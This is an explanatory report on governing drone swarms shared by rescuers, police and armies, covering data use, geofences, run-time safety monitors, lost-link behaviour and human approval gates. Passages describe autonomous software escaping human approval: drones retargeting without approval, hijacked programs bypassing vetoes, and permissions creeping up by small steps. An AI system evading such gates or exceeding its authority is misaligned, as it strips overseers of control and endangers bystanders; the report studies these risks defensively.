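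After flying drones over protests in 2025, the Texas state police made a stricter promise not to use the images to identify or investigate individuals, according to DRONELIFE (2025). Search software could enforce such a promise by blocking face searches on video from those flights. It could also separate searches by place and time, which help a rescuer check one hillside, from searches by appearance, which let an officer look for one person across the whole archive. Searching by appearance can also help find a lost child in a red jacket, so the fire service might allow it during a rescue search and switch it off afterwards.

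The Department of Homeland Security recently put drone video to a new use. In June 2025 its border agency flew Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The agency said the flights supported officer safety and did not monitor activities protected by the First Amendment, according to The War Zone's *Department Of Homeland Security Predator B Drones Are Orbiting Over Los Angeles*. On 10 June the department posted drone video of the protests on X. Palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* reports that the caption called the people in the video "rioters" and demanded that California politicians call them off. A letter from Senator Markey's office says the department added a dramatic soundtrack to the video, and accuses it of ignoring its own privacy assessment.

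It is unclear whether a Predator or a smaller drone took the video. Either way, images that the department described as protecting officers became part of a political argument within days. To prevent that, the department would have needed a rule on how images are used, such as requiring a privacy officer outside the press office to approve any publication. A rule that images be deleted after 30 days would not have prevented it.

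### Whether it may train models

The best argument for training on real rescues is that staged ones are poor substitutes. Longo notes that remote triage prototypes, which are meant to identify from the air who needs help first, often rely on healthy volunteers and simulated injuries. A recognition program trained only on video of actors lying on grass may miss a burnt man under a collapsed roof. The fire service would benefit directly if the maker improved the program with video from the valley.

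A model that has learned from the swarm's video to find people half hidden by trees can find survivors or soldiers, so the army would have a use for it too. Deleting the video afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it, and by then the maker may have shipped the updated model to every customer. People filmed during an evacuation have no practical way to object.

The fire service can use its contract to forbid the maker from training on the service's video without written permission. If the service gives permission, it can limit the clips to those a supervisor has checked and require a list of the model versions that used them. It could also insist that the improved version go only to rescue services. That restriction would cost the maker money, and a small fire service may lack the bargaining power to get it.

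### STEADFAST, a swarm for soldiers and rescuers

The Dutch project STEADFAST faces these problems from the start because it develops swarms for both groups. Tilburg University's *Large NWO grant for research into swarms of small drones* (2024) reports a grant of €2.7 million. The consortium includes the research institute TNO, the Dutch air force and the defence company Thales, according to the trade publication Computable. The project runs until December 2029. Its tiny drones are meant to fly low and work without satellite navigation.

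Tilburg University lists two unusual kinds of data in the project: data from dynamic vision sensors and data on the mental workload of the swarm's operators. Dynamic vision sensors report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. They produce less data than video cameras, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from their output, so it is not automatically anonymous.

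Longo's report, published in November 2026, is the public version of the project's first study of ethical, legal and social questions. It is a narrative review of existing literature. Longo did not test a swarm, and the report documents no case of STEADFAST data moving between civil and military users.

Its main argument is that the hardest problems arise where three levels meet: the operator's screen, the organisation around it, and public ideas about what counts as a crisis. In one of its two worked examples, remote triage, the screen shows a casualty with a single confidence score, which hides the reasons for doubt. The organisation then logs that the operator approved a category, but not how uncertain the category was. Over time, people may come to assume that only those the system can detect qualify for rescue. The log would still need fixing if the display improved, and fixing it would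 not help anyone the cameras missed.

In the second example, software can estimate operators' workload from their brain activity, heart rate or eye movements and hand tasks to the swarm when they seem overloaded. Longo warns that an employer could later use these measurements to decide on promotions or fitness for duty, and that staff in a hierarchy cannot easily refuse consent. Any limit on what a swarm records should therefore also cover data about its operators.

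Longo argues that putting a weapon on a rescue drone is only part of the dual-use problem. Datasets, algorithms and categories also move between users, in both directions. A system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance, and one that identifies vulnerable people may later pick out "suspicious" behaviour or easy targets. Military tools can also become ordinary police equipment. The report includes a question for developers about whether the same data fusion is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces", and how they keep the two apart. Longo does not claim that STEADFAST's software mixes them.

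The report recommends building limits on permitted uses into data architectures, access rights, interfaces and specifications from the start, "where feasible". It also endorses "hard stops" to keep a triage system from quietly becoming a surveillance or targeting system. It does not specify how to build either, and it lists how to secure such limits as an open question.

Separate labels for rescue and military detections would probably not be enough on their own. On a thermal camera, a wounded hiker and a wounded soldier both appear as warm shapes lying still, and a programmer can rename the label "victim" in a minute. It is harder to get around separate storage, with different encryption keys for rescue and military missions, and a software rule that sends rescue detections only to rescue crews. These measures cause a problem when soldiers and firefighters respond to the same flood and need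 one map. During the operation, they could share the positions of people who need help, while each group keeps its own video.

### Privacy law for the three users

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would normally cover the fire service's video if it shows identifiable people. The service can film a rescue without their consent, but it must state its purpose, collect only what that purpose requires and delete the data when it is no longer needed. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places also requires a written impact assessment beforehand. Giving the video to the police is a new use and needs its own legal basis.

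Police work falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which member states have written into national law. It requires time limits for deletion or regular review, and allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. Police must also distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims, witnesses and others. An officer has to make these distinctions if the swarm labels everyone "person", and a swarm that labels people "suspicious" may make them badly. Neither law generally covers military operations or national security, so limits on the army come mainly from national law and human rights treaties.

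American law is more fragmented. The Supreme Court has allowed police to look into a back garden from an aeroplane without a warrant, but it held in 2001 that aiming a thermal camera at a home to learn about its interior is a search. The most relevant ruling for swarms came in 2021 from a federal appeals court whose decisions bind only five states. Baltimore's police had used aeroplanes to photograph about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, yet the court held the programme unconstitutional because police could use the stored pictures to reconstruct individuals' movements. A swarm that combines twenty views to trace one route resembles that programme more than it resembles a single police drone.

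State laws add different limits:

- **Florida** bars police from gathering evidence by drone unless an exception applies, such as a warrant or imminent danger to life. Another exception lets them watch crowds of 50 or more if they have rules on storing and releasing the images.
- **Illinois** generally requires police to destroy drone data within 30 days unless a supervisor keeps particular information for a case, and it restricts facial recognition.
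- **California** classes police drones as military equipment, so elected officials must approve a policy for their use. State law sets no general deletion period for the video, and San Francisco's 30-day limit comes from a city ordinance.

San Francisco's voters loosened the city's controls on police technology in 2024. The *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12*, which criticises the new draft order, argues that a local vote cannot override the federal or state constitution.

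The army's rules depend on the kind of work a unit is doing. Under a 2016 Pentagon manual, intelligence units may deliberately collect information about "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents, only if they need it for an authorised mission and it fits a listed category. They generally have up to five years to decide whether they may keep it permanently. Other military units come under Directive 5200.27, which restricts collecting information about civilians unconnected with the Defense Department and normally requires units to destroy it within 90 days.

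The same video of a man on a hillside could therefore be kept for 90 days or five years, depending on which unit flew the drone. If the fire service borrows the army's swarm, the two should agree before launch that the video goes straight to the fire service's storage and that the army keeps no copy.

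## Limit how the swarm may change its route

Limits on recording depend on the drones being roughly where their owner expects them, but a swarm seldom flies exactly the routes it planned before take-off. In the valley, a drone may encounter an unmapped power line, smoke may fill a gully, or the wind may pick up. Jamming can make part of an army swarm's route unusable. If a drone fails, the others have to divide its strip among themselves.

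Replanning software generally looks for the shortest route that avoids a collision. In the simulated swarm that Park and colleagues describe, the supervising aircraft compares drones two at a time and swaps their destinations if this shortens their combined flight by more than a small margin. When the researchers removed one of the five drones, the software moved the destinations of the other four, which raised coverage from 83.1% to 85.8%. Neither calculation includes any information about who is on the ground, so a new route can be safe at every step and still break a rule.

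| Event | New route | Rule it may break |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke fills a gully | Along the main road | No flight over crowds, if evacuees are waiting there in their cars |
| A drone fails at the edge of the area | Its neighbour takes the strip and turns just outside the line | No flight across the boundary, which for an army may be a national border |
| The wind rises | Lower down, behind a row of houses | No filming through windows |

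In the third case, a boundary for the aircraft is not enough, because the camera can film beyond it. From 100 metres up, a camera tilted 30 degrees below the horizon points at ground 173 metres ahead (100 ÷ tan 30°), so a drone can stay well clear of a garden and still film it. The software has to keep the drone farther away or point the camera straight down near the houses.

### Green Wolf and automatic detours

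Military developers want drones to detour without waiting for an operator. In July 2026 two American companies, L3Harris (2026) and Shield AI (2026), published a joint statement announcing a flight test in which software rerouted drones this way. The test used Green Wolf, an L3Harris drone that carries jamming and detection equipment. Drones with electronic sensors picked up unknown signals and classified them. L3Harris's DiSCO system shared the threat data, and Shield AI's Hivemind software, running on the Green Wolf, sent the drones that followed "through a safe operating zone without human input".

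The companies had rehearsed this in February in a simulation connected to real equipment. According to L3Harris (2026), the system merged reports from several drones into one picture of the radio spectrum, and Hivemind used that picture to find safe zones. So the software decided both where it was dangerous to fly and how to avoid those areas.

The July statement is a vendor's account of a success on a test range. It gives no number of aircraft, length of detour or error rate, and does not describe any limit on where the software could send the drones. The missing limit matters most for governance, because an opponent who knows that a swarm avoids certain signals can use a cheap transmitter to divert it, perhaps towards a border.

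An army still has good reason to allow such detours, since a drone that waits for permission may be shot down. The fire service could use the same function to steer later drones around smoke the first one met. In both cases the danger map should only remove routes from the permitted area, never add any outside it. If no permitted route is left, the drone should hold or return and let a human amend the mission order.

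### Fences, heights and corridors

A geofence is usually a list of map points joined into a polygon, with a minimum and maximum altitude. The fire service would load the 4 by 5 kilometre rectangle from its mission order as the outer fence, with smaller keep-out fences inside it around a school or a hospital's landing pad.

A fence can also apply only at certain times. Suppose a rescue helicopter is due at 14:30 and the software closes a zone around its landing site then. A drone hovering inside at 14:29 will break the rule a minute later if it stays where it is. If the centre of the zone is 600 metres from its edge, a drone there needs 50 seconds to leave at 12 m/s. At least a minute before the zone closes, the software should therefore stop sending drones in and order out any that are still inside.

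Altitude bands separate drones with different tasks. Searching drones might fly 50 to 60 metres above the ground and returning drones 80 to 100 metres, with an empty layer between them. The software must use a terrain map to measure these heights from the ground directly below each drone. Many drones measure height from their take-off point instead, so a drone flying 60 metres above its launch site will hit the ground where the terrain rises by 70 metres.

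An outer fence alone allows a drone to fly anywhere in 20 square kilometres, so the mission order could add a corridor around each planned path. In the valley, a drone might be allowed to fly up to 150 metres off its path to avoid smoke without notifying anyone, and farther if the software notifies the operator. Over a town, the police might set the corridor at 30 metres so that drones keep to the streets residents have been told about.

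None of this stops a drone from flying over a crowd that nobody has marked on the map. For example, evacuees may gather at a bridge ten minutes after launch. The operator can draw a new fence around them, or the recognition software can count people and send the planner a request to turn away, but either response comes after a drone has detected the crowd, and probably after it has flown over some of it.

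### How much room a drone needs to stop

A drone can't stop the moment it reaches a fence, so it has to start braking some distance inside. That distance, the buffer, has three parts:

buffer = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error

The first part is the distance the drone covers while the software detects the problem and the drone tilts back to slow down. The second is the braking distance. A drone that slows steadily takes (speed ÷ braking) seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it travels speed² ÷ (2 × braking). The third allows for the gap between the drone's true position and the one its receiver measures.

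The fire service's quadcopters cruise at 12 m/s. They travel 12 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 24 metres while braking at 3 m/s². With a position error of 5 metres, they need 41 metres of clearance.

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Position error | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 6 m | 6 m | 5 m | 17 m |
| 12 m/s | 12 m | 24 m | 5 m | 41 m |
| 24 m/s | 24 m | 96 m | 5 m | 125 m |

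Doubling the speed from 12 to 24 m/s triples the buffer, because the braking distance quadruples. This is the main argument for a speed cap. At 12 m/s, the 41-metre buffer takes up less than 4% of the whole valley, and a camera that sees 40 metres to each side can still film almost to the fence. But if the police confine a drone to a city block 200 metres square, the same buffer takes up 65% of it. At 24 m/s the drone would need 125 metres on each side and could not fly there at all. A cap of 6 m/s near fences would solve most of this problem, but it would slow the search along the edges.

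A buyer should question the braking figure most. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, uses the same formula but derives braking from how far the drone can tilt, so 3 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 17 degrees. At 12 m/s, increasing the tilt to 30 degrees shortens the braking distance from 24 metres to 13, but a heavy payload or a strong tailwind may prevent a drone from braking that hard. A tailwind also increases ground speed. A quadcopter with an airspeed of 12 m/s and a tailwind of 8 m/s travels at 20 m/s over the ground and needs a buffer of about 92 metres.

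The formula stops working in strong enough wind. On 14 July 2023, a show company launched 500 drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* reports that the drones met winds more than twice the maker's limit of 8 m/s. They could not hold position, several flew through the geofence, and 427 ended up in the water. The control screen showed the wind speed but gave no alarm when it passed the limit, and the pilot did not know the wind display existed. A swarm's software should block a launch above the wind limit and warn the operator early enough to bring the drones down.

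Owners also need some empty ground outside the fence. In Melbourne the software turned a drone back if it crossed the fence, and shut down the motors if it stayed outside. If air resistance is ignored, a drone flying at 12 m/s that loses power at a height of 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands 54 metres further on. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) therefore counts the people in a "ground risk buffer" around the flying area as well as those beneath it. Cutting the motors may be the right last resort over burnt forest, but over a crowded street a falling drone is more dangerous than one that is slightly outside its fence and still under control.

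### When the reported position is wrong

A geofence relies on the position the drone calculates, which an attacker can falsify by transmitting imitation satellite signals, known as spoofing. If the signals shift the calculated position by 300 metres, the third part of the formula grows from 5 to 300 metres and the required buffer from 41 to 336 metres. No fixed buffer is enough, because the attacker can choose a larger shift.

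A worn part can have a similar effect. In March 2025, one of 540 show drones over Durham in England climbed out of formation. Britain's air accident investigators reported that the operator and manufacturers had concluded that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height (AAIB, 2025). The software calculated that the drone was descending, so it added thrust. The fence eventually cut the motors at 196 metres, but the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the empty zone, which extended 60 metres past the flying area.

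A drone can detect spoofing by comparing its satellite position with something that doesn't depend on satellites. It can match its camera picture to a stored map, or add up its own accelerations since the last reliable fix, though the second method drifts within minutes. Drones in a swarm can also measure the distances between them by radio and check these against their satellite positions. A simple spoofing transmitter tends to make every receiver in range compute the same position, which can't be right for twenty drones spread across a valley, but a better-equipped attacker may avoid this mistake.

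When the sources differ by more than, say, 20 metres, the drone should slow down and use its camera to steer away from the nearest fence, or land if it cannot. Steering by camera fails in thick smoke, which hides the ground.

### A simple monitor over a complex planner

Engineers can't test a planner that reshuffles twenty routes in every situation it might meet. Run-time assurance avoids the need to. The planner flies the drone most of the time, and a much simpler program takes over when the drone is about to break a limit. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has three parts besides the planner, and on a quadcopter they would work like this:

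1. The *monitor* calculates, perhaps ten times a second, how far the drone is from each fence in the direction it is moving, and compares the result with the buffer for its current speed.
2. The *switch* passes the planner's commands to the autopilot as long as there is enough room. When the drone comes within 41 metres of a fence at 12 m/s, the switch cuts the planner off.
3. The *fallback controller* brakes, hovers and flies back towards the permitted area by a simple rule that engineers have tested thoroughly.

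The switch should return control to the planner only when the drone is well clear of the fence, for instance 60 metres away. If it returned control at 41 metres, the planner might steer the drone straight back towards the fence, and control would keep passing between the two programs.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the American standards body ASTM International, applies this design to aircraft. It describes a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a complex function, and checks on the data they receive. A buyer can use the standard to ask for evidence about each part. The standard doesn't specify the limits, so a drone can comply with it and still enforce a fence in the wrong place.

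The monitor and switch must be in the flight software or on a separate chip, where a new mission program can't replace them. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a veto prevented no collisions when the compromised program had to carry it out.

The design has weaknesses that grow with the size of a swarm. All twenty drones run the same fallback controller, so one mistake in it affects them all at once. Hovering is safe for a single drone at the edge of a forest, but twenty that stop together may block each other's way home. A monitor can enforce only what a sensor or map can measure, such as height, speed and distance, so it can enforce "stay within 150 metres of the path" but not "do not alarm residents". If engineers set the buffer too cautiously, the fallback will interrupt the search so often that an operator will look for a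 way to turn it off.

### The wrong settings over Orlando

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew 500 light-show drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several collided just after take-off, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. In its final report, published in September 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found mistakes in settings that a second person could have caught.

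WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the board named the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site as the probable cause. The pilot had entered a point about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed. A correction to the centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The pilot had also entered the show's heading about seven degrees off, which moved the flying area about 18 metres closer to the audience.

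The rotation also moved the geofence, and NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* had already noted that this put the fence too close to the spectators. Twelve days before the show, the company had cut its standard fence buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old figure. In this software a larger buffer reduced safety, apparently because it let a drone go farther before the fence acted. The 41-metre buffer calculated above works the opposite way, so anyone who moves between products could easily adjust the buffer in the wrong direction.

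Neither figure would have helped much against the drone that hit the boy. It reached 66 miles per hour (about 30 m/s) before crossing the fence, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). At that speed, a drone covers 5 metres in less than 0.2 seconds. Only a greater distance between the flying area and the audience could have protected him.

The same seven-degree error would do more damage in the valley, because the displacement grows with distance. The corners of the search rectangle are 3.2 kilometres from its centre, so they would shift by about 390 metres. Every drone would stay inside the fence it had received, so run-time assurance would detect no violation.

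Two simple checks would catch most such errors. Each drone can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from its route and fence files, and stay on the ground if the number differs from the ground station's. This would catch drones that missed an update, but not a wrong heading that all of them share. To catch a shared error, someone other than the pilot should carry a drone to a landmark, such as a bridge, and confirm that the drone appears in the right place relative to the fence.

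Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent verification and locked settings. A fire service can copy the first three. It should also lock the speed cap and the buffer, but not the search area, because the commander has to redraw it as the fire moves. Crews will also find it harder to avoid rushing at a fire than at a show. The Orlando pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more pass through the checklist might have prevented the accident.

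The pilot also let the show continue after losing control of 43 drones, judging that trying to pause and recover the rest in mid-air could create new dangers. The remaining drones landed safely. An emergency stop that suits one drone may be the wrong response for hundreds flying close together.

### What a drone does when the radio goes silent

The same problem arises when the swarm loses contact with its operator, because each drone must then follow an instruction that someone chose before take-off. Four such instructions are common.

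| Instruction | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The way home is clear and the battery is sufficient | Many drones turn at once, or the straight line home crosses a keep-out area |
| Land | The battery is low or the position is unreliable | The ground below is a road, a lake or on fire |
| Hold | The gap is short | The battery runs down, or the wind is too strong |
| Continue | The operator expects gaps and the order is still valid | The situation has changed, or someone has cancelled the order |

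The choice depends on what has failed. At a Fourth of July show run by Great Lakes Drone Company, the drones were set to return to their launch point if a signal failed. In FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*, the pilot explained that several lost satellite positioning instead and began an emergency landing. They still received commands, but could not return without knowing their position. The company recovered 145 of its 200 drones, and the other 55 came down in a lake.

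Recalling a whole swarm at once can be worse than waiting. The Melbourne drones had no sensors to avoid one another, and the ATSB notes that commanding them all to return would probably have caused many collisions. When the control computer lost almost 400 of them within 20 seconds, some were holding position, some heading back and others landing.

The fire service's quadcopters can avoid one another, but they still have to queue to land. Suppose each drone that loses contact carries on for 20 seconds, because short gaps are common behind a ridge. It then climbs into the homebound band, holds for two minutes in case contact returns, and flies home along a corridor that the operator entered before launch. From three kilometres out, the flight home takes just over four minutes. If twenty drones land at one site 15 seconds apart, the last may wait nearly five minutes more. A drone could therefore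 need over 11 minutes of battery after losing contact. Flying out and sweeping its strip take another 32 minutes, so the total exceeds 43 minutes on a 40-minute battery, and the commander would have to search a smaller area.

Civil operators usually choose to have a drone return or land when it loses radio contact, because other pilots and people on the ground need to be able to predict where it will go. They can generally abandon a flight without serious consequences. An army expects jamming, and if its drones turned back whenever they lost radio contact, an enemy could end every mission with a transmitter. A drone flying straight home may also lead the enemy to its crew, and one that lands may be captured.

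In the 2010s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked on the fourth option in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, announced in November 2018, up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones took objectives from a human commander and looked for targets behind simulated air defences. When the testers cut communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft kept following the commander's plan, shared what information they could and changed their routes as new threats appeared. Automatic rerouting of the kind in the Green Wolf test therefore existed years before 2026.

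An unarmed reconnaissance swarm can reasonably continue its mission after losing contact if the fences and the expiry time stay in force and the loss gives the drones no new permissions. The unit can also set a recovery point away from its crew. But a drone that is out of contact won't receive a new fence, so before takeoff the army has to load every closure it can foresee, such as the hour when its own helicopters will cross the area.

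## Decide when the swarm must ask a human before going further

A drone can stay inside its fence and still do something its owner never meant to allow. In the valley, for example, it might leave its strip to follow a man along a track. Owners control such escalations with approval gates, which are points where the software must have a human's authorisation before it continues.

### Six rungs and three users

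The table lists actions roughly from least to most harmful. The last three columns suggest how far each user should be able to go.

| Action | Fire service | Police | Army reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe an area | Under the mission order | Under the mission order | Under the mission order |
| Follow a person or vehicle | If the operator approves | If a named officer approves | Under the mission order |
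| Identify a particular person | No | With the legal authority the case requires | If the commander approves |
| Warn by loudspeaker, or jam a radio | Warn only | Warn only | Either, if the commander approves |
| Pass a position to a weapon | No | No | If an officer approves each position |
| Strike | No | No | Not with camera drones; if armed, a person approves each target |

The same action can be routine for one user and an escalation for another. Following a vehicle is routine for an army swarm sent out to follow trucks, but it changes the purpose of a fire service drone's flight.

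The order of the rungs is also approximate. A loudspeaker that tells evacuees which road is open comes after face matching in the table, but the fire service has good reason to allow the loudspeaker and forbid face matching. Approval for one action should therefore never include the actions listed before it. Warning and jamming also need separate approvals, because a jammer can block rescuers' radios and emergency calls. US law generally bars local agencies from using jammers.

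### What each gate has to settle

For each gate, the owner has to decide who answers, what that person sees, how long an approval lasts and what the drone does if no answer comes. The settings below are examples.

| Gate | Who decides | What they see | How long approval lasts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a walker (fire service) | Operator | Ten seconds of video, a map, the strip that would go unsearched | Two minutes, one drone | The drone marks the place and resumes its strip |
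| Match a face (police) | Officer named in the order, after any court approval | The picture, its quality, the person sought | One comparison | No comparison |
| Direct evacuees by loudspeaker (fire service) | Incident commander | The words, the area, the latest position of the fire | Ten minutes, or until the fire turns | A recorded message that gives no directions |
| Jam a transmitter (army) | Commander | Frequencies, range, who else uses them | 30 seconds | No jamming |
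| Send a position to artillery (army) | Officer at headquarters | Video, time of the sighting, people nearby | Two minutes, or until the target moves | The position stays on the headquarters map, marked unapproved |
| Strike (an armed version) | Commander, under the rules of engagement | The same, plus the area the explosion would affect | One target, one attack | No strike |

In almost every row, the swarm takes the less intrusive course if no human answers. The loudspeaker is a partial exception because saying nothing to people near a fire is also dangerous, so the commander approves a harmless message before launch.

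An approval gate also has to allow for how fast the situation changes. When a drone takes a closer look from 10 metres up, its camera covers about 13 metres of ground, so a person in the middle who starts walking at 1.5 metres per second leaves the picture in just over four seconds. No operator can give a considered answer in that time. If the drone climbs to 100 metres while it waits, the camera covers 133 metres and can keep the walker in view for about 44 seconds without the drone following. The camera also records less detail from there, so waiting intrudes less on the walker than the closer look did.

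The separate program that checks tasks against the mission order can enforce these gates too. *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by BAE Systems' technology director, describes a layer of fixed rules that checks every proposed action against human authorisation, rules of engagement and geofences. The same checks apply to split-second reactions and long-term plans. The article opens with a drone team that finds a target, plans the strike and then stops to ask a human. This scene illustrates the company's intended design, not a test result. The design is sound because a planner that could skip the check when time is short would skip it when the stakes are highest.

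### Fewer permissions at once, more only with a signature

A drone's permissions can also grow when it changes roles. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for changing a robot's role, or "caste". Under the protocol, a robot can move to a role with fewer permissions without asking a human, but it needs the operator's digital signature to move to one with more.

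The operator first lists the actions each role permits and ranks the roles. If role *c* ranks at or below role *c′*, written *c* ⪯ *c′*, then every action that *c* permits must also be on the list for *c′*. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of roles have no ranking. A fire service might set up these roles:

| Role | Permitted actions | Longest time over one person |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Pass on radio messages | 0 minutes |
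| Searcher | The same, plus sweep a strip | 0 minutes |
| Inspector | The same, plus descend for a closer look | 2 minutes |
| Follower | The same, plus follow a person briefly | 5 minutes |
| Tracker | The same, plus follow a person for longer | 10 minutes |
| Announcer | Pass on radio messages and use a loudspeaker | 0 minutes |

The software then sorts each proposed change into one of three classes:

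- **Automatic.** The new role permits only some of the actions the old one did, as when an inspector becomes a searcher again.
- **Countersigned.** The new role permits more, but only in ways the operator has agreed in advance to consider, as when a searcher becomes an inspector.
- **Operator only.** The operator has reserved the role, as an army might reserve any role that carries a weapon, or the change fits neither class above. A searcher that wants to become an announcer falls here, because neither role's list contains the other's. The operator examines each such request individually.

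A ceiling limits how far small increases can add up. The operator chooses a baseline role, *c*\*, and a bound, *B*, for each quantity that matters. The protocol admits a countersigned change to role *c′* only if Δ(*c*\*, *c′*) ≤ *B*, where Δ is how far the new role exceeds the baseline. For example, if the quantity is minutes over one person, the baseline is searcher and the bound is six minutes, the protocol rejects any role that would allow a drone more than six minutes beyond the searcher's limit.

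1. A searcher asks to become an inspector. The new role is 2 minutes above the baseline, so the operator may sign.
2. The inspector asks to become a follower. That is 5 minutes above the baseline, so the operator may sign again.
3. The follower asks to become a tracker. That is 10 minutes above the baseline, so the protocol refuses, even if the operator signs.

If the software measured each step from the drone's current role, the increases would be 2, 3 and 5 minutes. All three are below the six-minute limit, so the drone would end up as a tracker. Dropping to relay first doesn't get around the limit, because the software still measures from the searcher role, and only the operator can change that baseline.

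A separate allowance, called a ratification token, does run down with use. It represents signatures the operator has given in advance. If one 12-minute token covers the whole swarm, six closer looks of two minutes each can go ahead without a live answer from a human. Someone must sign and issue a new token before the seventh. The token only determines whether a human must answer now, and the ceiling applies either way.

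The ceiling limits which roles a drone can take but not how often it can take them. A drone could become an inspector ten times in a row without exceeding the ceiling, which was the loophole in the valley's mission order. The token would at least send the seventh request to a human. The protocol also checks each drone's role separately, so four followers could each trail the same man for five minutes. The fire service would still need a limit for each place, such as the 500-metre rule for repeated closer looks.

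Other robots must acknowledge even an automatic change, so that one faulty robot cannot put a false record in the log. In a swarm of 20, the formula requires 14 acknowledgements. A drone behind a ridge may not reach 14 others, and under a strict reading it would then keep permissions it was trying to give up. The drone should stop using those permissions at once and complete the record later.

Qin and colleagues tested the protocol in simulated hospital, factory and defence patrol fleets. The table gives the median delay before a robot could take on a role with fewer permissions.

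| Robots | Without the checks | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 ms | 6.0 ms |
| 50 | 3.4 ms | 11.3 ms |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 17.7 ms |

These delays are negligible for a search, since a quadcopter flying at 12 metres per second covers about 21 centimetres in 17.7 milliseconds. The token covered 70 to 72% of requests for more permissions, and the rest needed a live signature. Doubling the token's size raised the share to 87%, and halving it cut the share to 40%. The simulation assumes that the operator's live answer takes a median of 85 milliseconds. That is long enough for a message to reach a workstation and return, but far too short for a person to look at a picture, so the results don't measure how long a real approval would take.

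The researchers also made 7,500 attempts at each of four attacks, and the protocol admitted none. Its rules exclude all four, so this mainly confirms that the program follows its rules. A more informative comparison is with a weaker version that required a valid operator's signature but had no ceiling and did not check where a sensor reading came from. It stopped forged signatures but let through every attempt to add up small increases, to drop a role and climb back, or to invent a reason for the change. A gate that checks only whether the operator signed would have the same weakness.

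The test used no physical robots, and the model leaves out the worst radio congestion in a large swarm. The program also accepted a copy of an old request as new and did not reject an out-of-date sensor reading. Each approval in the valley should therefore carry a single-use serial number and an expiry time. The protocol cannot help if someone steals the operator's key. It also cannot stop a hijacked drone from following someone without asking for approval, though the other drones would not record the flight as authorised.

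### Approving one target or a whole area

An operator can approve each action individually or give standing approval, which authorises a class of actions in advance within a set area and time. The valley order uses both methods. Any drone may take a closer look during the next 35 minutes, but it must get separate approval before following anyone.

In several armed systems, an operator must approve each target. The Straits Times reports that Pasika, made by the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, flies drones to a set area, where they circle until an operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. In a live-fire test in the United States, one operator authorised three drones to attack three targets, and the drones found their own way to them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

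Swarmer's software, which Ukrainian units use in combat, also leaves the choice of target to a person. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group as one scout drone and two bombers, with an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets the zone to search, picks targets from the scout's video and orders the strike. The drones decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery and remaining bombs. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that one unit had used the system more than 100 times. Fink and Westlake (2026) also write in *NATO Drones* that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. They work on Swarmer's products, and they cite the company's figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

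Once an operator approves an attack by a Swarmer swarm, the bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed, and each may carry up to 25 small bombs. In that time, medics could arrive or survivors could surrender. The operator can abort, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute to avoid enemy interference, so an order to stop could be delayed by almost a minute. Limiting each approval to a set number of bombs as well as a target would reduce the risk of bombing medics or surrendering survivors, but would require a second request when the first attack fails.

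A Swedish trial went further towards standing approval. In a winter demonstration, which the press reported in September 2026, a drone using software from the start-up Scaleout Systems searched for vehicles, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. A person set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn. People had thus approved the area and the kind of target, and the software chose the vehicle.

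A pilot stood by to take over, so the trial did not show how the drone would behave if nobody could stop it. The trial took place on a test range, and Tom's Hardware found no purchase order or use in combat.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software in another winter test. The drone scores each vehicle it detects and keeps updating the list, so a higher-scoring vehicle that appears later can become the new target without anyone's approval. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. Both functions make sense under standing approval but undermine approval of a single target. A person might approve one truck, and the drone might lose sight of it behind a barn and then pursue another of the same model. To preserve the person's choice, the software would have to lock onto the approved vehicle and request approval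 again if the drone lost sight of it.

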